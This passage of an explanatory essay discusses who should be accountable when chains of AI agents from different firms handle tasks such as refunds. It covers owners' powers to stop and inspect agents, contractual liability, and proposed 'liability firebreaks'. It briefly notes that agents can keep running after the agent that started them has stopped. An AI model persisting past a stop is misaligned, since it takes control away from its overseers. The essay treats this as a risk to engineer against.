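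Giving each agent its own owner isn't enough, because four owners who share the losses have the same reason to skip the $30 check. A single owner for the whole chain faces the full $100 loss, so she has a reason to pay for the check. To be held accountable fairly, she also needs to be able to see every handover, change the limits and stop all the agents at once. Stopping them all takes some engineering because, as Reid and colleagues warn, agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

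A single company can give one person these powers. It is much harder when the agents belong to different firms, and a retailer may be in that position without having planned it, because a customer can send an agent of her own to claim a refund. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, which leave an owner with very different powers:

| | One firm runs every agent | Several firms follow shared rules | Agents meet on the open internet |
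|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the work | She can stop the whole chain | She can stop her own firm's agents and ask the others to stop theirs | She can stop only her own firm's agents |
| Seeing the record | All of it | Her own part, plus whatever the rules require others to share | Usually only her own side |
| Recovering a loss | The firm bears it | She can claim under the agreement | She may not know whom to claim from |

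One owner can't realistically control a chain that crosses several firms, but one firm can still answer to the customer for all of it. Under the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, liability passes up the chain of contracts, and no firm can escape it by blaming a subcontractor. If a courier's agent wrongly confirms a return and the retailer's customer loses $5,000, the customer claims from the retailer, and the retailer claims from the courier. If the courier's contract caps its liability at $1,000, the retailer loses $4,000, which gives it a good reason to negotiate a better contract or check returns itself.

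The law doesn't guarantee this result. Gabison and Xian explain that American principals are often liable for the wrongs of their employees but generally not for those of independent contractors. They think a principal whose agent picks other agents badly may still be liable for negligent supervision. But the injured person would have to prove carelessness, which is difficult when the records are spread across several firms.

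For long chains of agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Since software can't pay, the firm behind it would have to accept the liability and have enough money to cover it. This seems the most workable version of a single owner, because the customer always knows which firm to claim from and no firm has to control another's software.

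Stopping the chain for approval at every handover to another firm would bring back approval fatigue. The retailer would do better to stop the chain only when a mistake would be expensive and the next firm accepts no liability for it.
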